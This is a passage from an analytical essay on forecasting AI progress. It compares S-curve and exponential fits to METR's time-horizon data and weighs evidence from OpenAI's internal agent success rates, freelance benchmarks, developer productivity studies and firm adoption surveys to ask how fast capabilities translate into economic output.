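where b is the quality of the base model and r the quality of its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. For a model that doesn't reason, r is zero. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Growth then tapers off unless developers find another improvement on the scale of reasoning.

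They also prove a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together, with inflection points at regular intervals. With three curves, each at first grows exponentially, like e^x, so their product grows like e^(3x). As the curves level off one after another, the exponent falls towards 2x, then x, and then the product stops growing. Over a limited period, the result can easily look like a single exponential.

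In this simplified version, the percentage growth rate can only fall over time, but in METR's data it has risen, with a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted can produce a rising rate because of its "1 +" term, which allows reasoning to add nothing at first and then speed up growth when it arrives. So the data don't rule out their account, but the theorem gives it less support than it seems to.

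The idea is reasonable and fits the one-off gains discussed in the previous section. Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible, that no one can settle the question from the data alone, and that experts in the field will have to judge whether another breakthrough is coming. They do not claim to have shown that AI is about to stop improving.

### What later models showed

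The simple S-curve, which implied a ceiling of about 200 minutes, failed almost immediately. METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues did not include that model in their February 2026 preprint. The confidence interval for that estimate started at 110 minutes, so the estimate could not refute the curve on its own. METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the preprint, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

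Part of the gap arises because METR changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours. That is about the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval and less than half its central estimate.

The version with separate curves for base models and reasoning is harder to judge, because its forecasts stay close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about six and a half hours by that date. Opus 4.6 passed that in February, so the forecasts from both this version and the original exponential were too low. The early results of 2026 are evidence against the seven-month doubling time as well as the plateau, and they favour the faster trend since 2024.

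The two forecasts differ on growth after the summer of 2026. Once reasoning has passed its inflection point, the reasoning term in the formula can at most double. In its November update, METR still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check, and GPT-6 Astra was slightly above the trend on Epoch's index in September. These results are some evidence against an imminent plateau, but a few months is a short time to detect a slowdown, especially when horizons exceed what METR can measure reliably.

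### Why past fit cannot choose between the curves

Suppose a horizon of one hour is initially doubling every four months. It could continue to grow exponentially, or follow one of two S-curves with ceilings of 128 hours and 1,024 hours.

| Months | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 128 hours | S-curve, ceiling 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 14.2 | 15.8 |
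| 24 | 64 hours | 43 | 60 |
| 28 | 128 hours | 64 | 114 |
| 36 | 512 hours | 102 | 341 |

An S-curve is lower than the matching exponential by exactly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 1% of its ceiling it is 1% lower, and at 11% it is 11% lower. At the midpoint it is half as high as the exponential.

After 16 months, the lower S-curve is at 14.2 hours and the exponential is at 16. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. With that much uncertainty, one model's result might not be enough to tell the curves apart even at the S-curve's midpoint, where they differ by a factor of two. Using several models would help, and so would comparing growth rates, since the lower S-curve grows only 1.5-fold between months 24 and 28 while the exponential doubles. By month 24, however, the S-curve has already reached a third of its ceiling.

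The same data are consistent with the ceiling of 1,024 hours, or with one a thousand times higher, which is why METR distrusts fitted ceilings. An exponential that has fitted well for seven years shows only that growth was not close to its ceiling for most of that time. The ceiling could be close now, because exponential growth covers most of the distance in the last few doublings.

### Alexander's reply and the Lindy rule

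In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander collects cases where forecasters expected a trend to flatten too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that declines in national birth rates would slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. South Korea's may have levelled off recently, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander's leading example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

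These examples show that experts can predict too early, for many years in a row, that a trend will bend. They can't show how often that happens, because Alexander chose them for their wrong forecasts. It would be just as easy to collect trends that people extended too far.

When we don't understand what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of a visitor to two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago, it is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because the visitor would have to have arrived in the last hour of a gap of at least 100,000 years. If the other erupted ten minutes ago, it is quite likely to erupt again within the hour.

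The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose we encounter a trend at a random moment in its life, and it has lasted T years so far. It is equally likely that we are in its first half or its second, so there is a 50% chance that it will last at least another T years. More generally, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years before he wrote. The median forecast is that it will last seven more years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, the figure he gives. The middle 80% of the forecast runs from about nine months to 63 years. The forecast is a useful warning against confident predictions of a plateau next year, but it hardly helps someone decide how many data centres to build.

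The answer also depends on which trend we mean. Alexander writes that we should count from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's series grew noticeably faster from about 2024, so by that rule the current trend was only two years old and had a 50% chance of changing within another two. The change could also be a further acceleration. A forecaster asking whether AI will keep improving at all should use the longer period, but one who relies on the 89-day doubling time should use the shorter one.

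Testing the rule on history is less informative than it sounds. If we apply it once a year to a trend that lasted 40 years, it predicts too early an end during the first 20 years and too late an end during the last 20. It is right about half the time, as it is meant to be, but the same would be true for any trend that ends. The forecast also gets longer as the trend gets older, so the rule predicts the most remaining years just before the trend ends.

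### Trends that stopped

Processor clock speeds are the standard example. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest chip in 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast. In 2003 the trend was 32 years old, so the Lindy rule implied a 6% chance that it would end within two years, but it ended the next year. In 2024 the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz. At the old rate of growth, they would have reached about 670.

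Clock speeds alone gave no warning of the 2004 plateau, but chip designers had one because faster chips were producing more heat in the same small area. In 2001, Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that if this continued, processors would have the power density of a nuclear reactor within a few years. Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on one chip, so computing power kept growing after clock speed stopped rising. The plateau in clock speed was therefore a misleading guide to what computers would be able to do.

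Aircraft speed had no such replacement. The record rose from about 50 kilometres an hour for the Wright brothers in 1903 to about 3,530 for an American spy plane in 1976, which is still the record for jet aircraft. Applied in 1974, the rule would have given a chance below 3% that the rise would end within two years. Alexander describes the rise as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one took over. The formula Ge and colleagues use for AI describes growth in the same way. He thinks an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last generation, and an economist could have seen that no government or airline would pay enough to develop the next.

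For AI, both kinds of knowledge are incomplete. Companies announce data centres years ahead, so forecasters can estimate how long compute will keep growing. They can also compare the cost of that growth with what customers pay, but they have no similar way to predict new training methods, such as the one that produced reasoning models.

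## Performance on real work

Continued doubling of the horizon on METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks would matter to the economy only if the trend carried over to jobs people need done. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents complete tasks assigned by the companies' own staff. These agents fail at much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend suggests, but OpenAI's success rates have risen quickly.

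### What OpenAI measured

Researchers at OpenAI use coding agents for tasks ranging from writing software to monitoring training runs. In September 2026, OpenAI explained how it counts the agents' successes. An AI classifier judges whether the agent did what the researcher asked. The company groups tasks by how long it estimates a person would have taken, and leaves out those with unclear outcomes.

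In an update on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Completion rates vary widely between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
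| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure, which are broader categories, come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October.

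With such a wide spread, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks in the last row. If researchers gave it only that kind of coding in March, but by October 39% of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were still coding, its success rate would rise from 25% to 46%. The example is extreme, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. The company's September figures give some reason for concern, because monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at which agents do best, were among the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August.

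The mix of tasks can also hide progress. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder jobs, and OpenAI says its staff increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. The success rates may therefore understate or overstate how much the agents improved.

Unaided success is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who types one correction and gets back six hours of work still saves most of a day. Failures also set a researcher back less when agents work in parallel, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four at once. If four agents each attempt a three-hour task, about 1.8 of them will succeed on average, though someone still has to check which ones did.

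The researchers behave as if the agents are useful. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In a survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its members, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. But the survey question was hypothetical, and researchers don't pay for their own use of the agents.

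### Two horizons from the same data

Converting these results into time horizons lets us compare them with METR's. For each month, the calculation below draws a logistic curve, the same kind METR uses, through OpenAI's two success rates. It treats every task in a range as having the length at the range's geometric midpoint, about 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer one. The horizons are the author's calculations, not OpenAI's figures.

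| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0-fold |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The same four percentages imply that the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months and that the 80% horizon stayed almost flat, so they can be cited for very different claims about progress. At these rates, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the pace of METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months.

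The gap between the two horizons widened because success rates rose faster on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The constant β, which sets the curve's steepness, fell from 1.0 to 0.66. The 80% horizon was a quarter as long as the 50% horizon in March and an eighth as long in October.

The October estimate at 50% is the most trustworthy of the four, because 133 minutes lies inside the range of two to four hours. The March figure of 51 minutes is somewhat below that range and both 80% horizons are far below it, so they are extrapolations, and small errors in the data change them a great deal. If the agents had completed 38% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 7 minutes instead of 16. If they had completed 32%, it would have been 28 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 121 and 141 minutes in either case.

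The fitted curves make agents that got better at long tasks appear less reliable at short ones. The curves cross at about eight minutes, which would mean that agents got worse between March and October at any task shorter than that. It is much more likely that the logistic curve is the wrong shape for short tasks. Success rates on tasks of 10 or 20 minutes would settle the matter better than any curve fitted to longer tasks.

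### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

METR cannot reliably measure the horizons of the newest models, so some forecasters estimate them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares such estimates with AI companies' own data. For the same models at 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

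The ratios are larger still if the comparison uses the best model available from any developer on 1 September. The index then implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply that his estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 13 and 16 minutes calculated above. Naam takes the Google data from the documentation of Gemini 4 Argon.

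Naam praises the forecasters and says they did their best before anyone had data from real workplaces. Now that such data exist, he wants them to stop being "AI theorists" and become "AI empiricists". He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. His further conclusions about AI systems that improve themselves depend on additional assumptions.

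A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real tasks doubles every five months, as the 50% horizon did, it will reach the current benchmark estimate in about two years. If it doubles every 19 months, it will take about eight years, and the benchmark estimate will be much higher by then. A forecast therefore depends more on how fast real performance improves than on the size of the gap, and the 80% horizon is the weakest part of the evidence about that rate.

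Naam is right about how well agents currently perform on real work. A benchmark horizon of 16 hours does not mean that an agent can reliably finish two days of a researcher's work. His claim that real progress is slow is much less secure, because it depends on measuring horizons at an 80% success rate rather than 50%.

### Three objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections, one of which is that Epoch's index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. METR's measurements give this some support. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about an hour in February. If that had doubled every 89 days, the fastest rate METR has measured for its 50% horizon, it would have reached about five hours by 1 September, not 26.7. Naam's estimate for OpenAI would then be too short by a factor of 25 instead of 133. Much of the largest ratio therefore comes from converting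 index scores into hours, but a 25-fold gap is still very large.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published task results as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticises it for this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic in November and concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted some of the key evidence. That finding doesn't show how often agents finish the tasks that Anthropic's staff give them. Even if horizons double every four months, Anthropic would need a lead of about 20 months to explain a 33-fold gap. Its public models were level with OpenAI's on Epoch's index in November, so its unreleased models would have to account for nearly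 all of that lead.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR designs tasks that can be solved, but a researcher at work may ask an agent for something that nobody could do, such as repairing a fault on a machine it has no permission to open. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

If, for illustration, 15% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's ranges are impossible, the October success rates on the remaining tasks are 54% and 41%. The same calculation then gives an 80% horizon of 34 minutes in October, up from 17 in March, so a trend that looked almost flat becomes a doubling in seven months. This assumption would also cut the 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work roughly in half. The benchmark would still be far ahead, but most of the evidence that reliability has stalled would be gone.

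People would not reach 80% on every job either. In METR's tests, skilled people completed only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. The fairest comparison would measure how often OpenAI's researchers succeed, within the estimated time, at the same tasks they give to agents.

### What makes real tasks harder

Benchmark tasks come with an exact description of what the agent should produce. At work, finding that out is often part of the job. Lee points out that what needs doing may be unclear, and that the goal can change during a project. A manager who asks for a report on falling sales may want to know which product to drop, or may need something to show the board. An employee who has sat in the meetings can guess which, but an agent has only the request and the files it can open.

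Real tasks also depend on other people and other tasks. An agent may write a piece of software in ten minutes and then wait two days for a colleague to approve it, or discover that another team has changed the part of the system it was building on. The time horizon is measured in human working time, which doesn't include the waiting, so it can grow without the project finishing much sooner.

A benchmark also counts all failures equally, although some are far more expensive than others. Suppose an agent saves a company $200 of labour each time it succeeds and succeeds 99% of the time, but each failure destroys data worth $50,000. On average the company gains $198 and loses $500 per task, so it is better off without the agent. The company can limit the damage with backups, restricted permissions or human approval for risky steps. These take time to set up and use, and they keep the agent from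 doing some of the work by itself.

Many results have no automatic check, which makes it harder to train models on such work by reinforcement learning and leaves the agent with no test to run before it hands over the result. Even in programming, where tests exist, code can pass all of them and still be hard to read or maintain. SWE-bench tests models on fixing problems in real open-source projects. Many solutions that pass its tests would not be merged into the project, according to the title of a March 2026 note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

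According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on the more open-ended tasks METR added to its tests in November. He welcomed the new tasks but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients had already paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 freelance projects, worth about $600 on average, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs at pro*, the best agent's success rate by this standard rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months.

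Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. The evaluators could judge only 218 of its projects because the US government restricted access to the model before they had finished. Even if it had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in second place at 8.3%. A client who gave Fable 5 one of these projects would be disappointed about five times out of six, but the success rate had grown sixfold since the first results. OpenAI's data also show low but fast-growing performance, though a changing mix of tasks complicates those figures. Here, outside evaluators judged a fixed set of projects, so a changing mix cannot explain the rise.

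Newer models do not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro completed 1.25% of the projects, less than much older systems. The projects in the index are separate, and each comes with a written brief and an example of a good result for comparison, so the index leaves out some of the difficulties of working inside a company.

The researchers tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators, who are expensive. The judge ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of work current agents do badly.

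This matters for OpenAI's figures because the company also uses an AI system to judge success. Its classifier may be more accurate, since it counts only tasks with a clear outcome, and a working program is easier to recognise than a good building. But TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier misses some of them, the true success rate in October was below 46%. The trend would still be sound if the classifier overstated success by as much in March, though better agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

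### Do agents save time?

An agent that completes a task can still waste its user's time if explaining the task and repairing the result takes longer than doing the work, while a failed attempt can save time if it leaves behind something useful. METR therefore ran a randomised trial in 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They expected before the trial that AI would make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had, by about 20%.

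That result is out of date because it concerns models from early 2025, and it covers people who already knew their code very well. Their mistaken impression is still a reason to be cautious about user surveys. In another survey at OpenAI, for example, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. Such a lopsided answer probably reflects a real benefit, but it doesn't measure how much time the model saves.

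When METR repeated the trial with newer models, the data suggested that AI now speeds developers up materially. But the trial no longer worked properly, because some developers refused to take part rather than do without AI, and others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its raw data show.

This effect can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer keeps four of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the remaining six take five and a half hours with AI instead of six, a saving of only 8%. Even if the researchers assign those six tasks at random, they can still underestimate the saving across all of the developer's work.

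Parallel agents cause a different problem, because timing each task can make a speedup look like a slowdown. A developer who runs three agents at once might finish three tasks in 90 minutes, when each would have taken an hour by hand. That is three hours of work in half the time, but each task is recorded as taking 90 minutes instead of 60. A study could avoid this by measuring how much people finish in a week, but it would then have to compare tasks of different size and quality.

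METR is changing the design of these trials and exploring other methods, such as using a program to estimate from transcripts how much time the agents saved. With this method, developers would not have to give up AI for half their tasks. But a transcript shows only what happened with the agent, so someone still has to estimate how long the developer would have needed without it.

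## How gains spread through the economy

Before an AI model can raise a company's output, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and firms often have to reorganise their work around it. Even then, an agent that saves a developer a day a week raises output only if the company uses that day productively. A critic can therefore accept rapid improvement in AI capabilities and still expect the economy to change slowly.

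### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They describe four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan uses programming as an example in a talk for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. A language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and after full adaptation most software might be tailored to one person.

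Each stage can only go so fast. Developers have to make a capable model reliable, users have to learn what it is good for, and organisations, laws and customs have to change. The last stage usually takes longest. Narayanan gave O'Reilly the example of factory electrification, which at first brought little advantage. Many owners replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place. Better motors alone would not have produced the big gains, which came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work.

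In their guide to "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers predate today's coding agents and are surely too low now, but counting users still makes adoption look much deeper than it is.

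### The case for fast change

Some forecasters expect adoption to get cheaper as AI systems improve, because a capable system might advise a firm on how to reorganize around it, something an electric motor could not do for a factory owner rearranging machines. Software updates also reach every user at once, so a firm that already uses a coding agent gets the next model without installing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that deployment is now instantaneous, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

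The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. Their essay gave hospital software for predicting sepsis as an example of slow adoption. A hospital has to buy such a tool, connect it to its records and train its staff. Doctors who want advice from ChatGPT can just open it, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures are from about the same time but measure different things, and neither shows how often a doctor changed a treatment because of the answer.

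The AI Futures Project also expects the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. Its scenario could therefore still happen if hospitals and shops adopted AI slowly, although a forecast of rapid change across the whole economy would then be wrong.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a different explanation for slow adoption. He thinks people blame diffusion when the models lack abilities that most jobs require, above all learning on the job. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for every small task of this kind, which a person learns while working.

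If AI systems could learn like that, Patel expects firms to adopt them faster than they hire people. A new system could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and copying a system that already worked well would avoid the risk of a bad hire. Patel's view implies that adoption should speed up as models improve, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone will not remove the main obstacles. *AI is not normal technology* adds that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but this is a poor reason to conclude that AI resembles earlier technologies.

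### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes 60% of it ten times faster. Six hours of work shrink to 36 minutes, but the other four hours remain, so the job takes 4.6 hours. It goes about 2.2 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
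|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI covers only 60% of a job, doing that part a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster hardly helps. Extending AI to 90% of the job helps much more. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to how much of a job AI can do than to how fast it does it.

The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, but it may change. If the worker in the example spends an extra hour checking the AI's output, the job takes 5.6 hours and the speedup falls to 1.8. A firm can also shrink the remaining work by dropping some of it or accepting a lower standard.

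### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.1 times as many.

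This is close to the 2.2 in the example, but it doesn't confirm the formula, since nobody measured what share of the developers' work AI had taken over. AI also may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also treat the company as an upper bound, because it paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged people to experiment.

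The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising until it had roughly doubled after nine months. This looks like the learning curve that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it took months rather than decades. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the estimate for older projects is statistically uncertain. Older projects also used older technology, so the comparison can't show whether the models were worse at that code or the company's habits for working on it were harder to change.

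The bottleneck appeared in code review. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures allow a rough test of the formula. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), not much more than the number of reviewers. If people had kept commenting on the same share of pull requests, the company's total output could have grown only 1.7-fold without more human reviewing. It got past this bottleneck by letting software do the reviewing. Reassuringly, developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, but that measure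 misses many defects and doesn't capture whether the code will be harder to maintain.

Human review has also become less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. But for "fleet operators", a group that automates particularly heavily, the review rate dropped from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

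### From code to released software

Turning a merged pull request into a product that people use takes further work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this later stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task alone. To avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI undetected, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

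| What they counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The simple formula gives the same 1.3-fold gain if AI does 23% of the work instantly and leaves the rest unchanged. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release.

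They then looked at four app marketplaces. New apps multiplied on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, increased somewhat on Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and more new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie.

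The link between code and output was even weaker at an earlier stage of the technology. *Who is using AI to code? (2026)* estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Much of this code presumably replaced code that people would have written themselves.

Gains at the end of the chain have still grown, from a 10% increase in releases with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three generations of tools together. Demirer and colleagues' model helps explain this, because a tool that works at a later stage leaves fewer human stages between its output and the finished product. Autocomplete only helps write lines of code, while the newest agents produce whole pull requests. If later tools take over reviewing and releasing, the gap between 180% and 30% should narrow.

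### Adoption by American firms

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Such expectations have become fairly accurate. In a government paper reported by TechInformed, over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were. If adoption keeps rising by about three points every six months, half of all firms will use AI in roughly five years. Adoption often speeds up midway, so it will probably take less time than that, but the survey does not yet show anything like the doubling every few months that METR has measured.

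The percentage using AI depends heavily on whom a survey counts and how it weights them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the figure for the turn of the year at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Poleg's summary of the Census data shows that by August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them probably did so without their employer's involvement, as the AI Futures Project describes for doctors.

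Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Because the new question is broader, joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption. Under the old question, adoption rose 68% from a low base in the year to September 2025.

AI use has spread faster than its reported effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The gains at those companies could have grown, but wider use had not led a larger share of companies to notice a gain.

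### Which changes are already dramatic

Programming has changed dramatically. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote almost none of the pull requests before the mandate and about 90% by April 2026. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) describes how such a change can go unnoticed. The advances of 2025 were mostly incremental and appeared in coding agents that few people outside the profession use, while ordinary ChatGPT users already had a model good enough for their questions.

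AI companies' revenue is another clear case. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year. Patel expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, and revenue is well ahead of that pace. But he points out that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so the companies' combined revenue is at most a little over 1% of those wages.

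AI companies' revenue can also grow much faster than their customers' output. At He and colleagues' company, spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, about 20-fold, while each developer's output rose about 1.7-fold. The spending may still be worthwhile, since $856 is small compared with a developer's monthly salary. But a tripling of AI revenue does not mean that AI's contribution to the economy has tripled.

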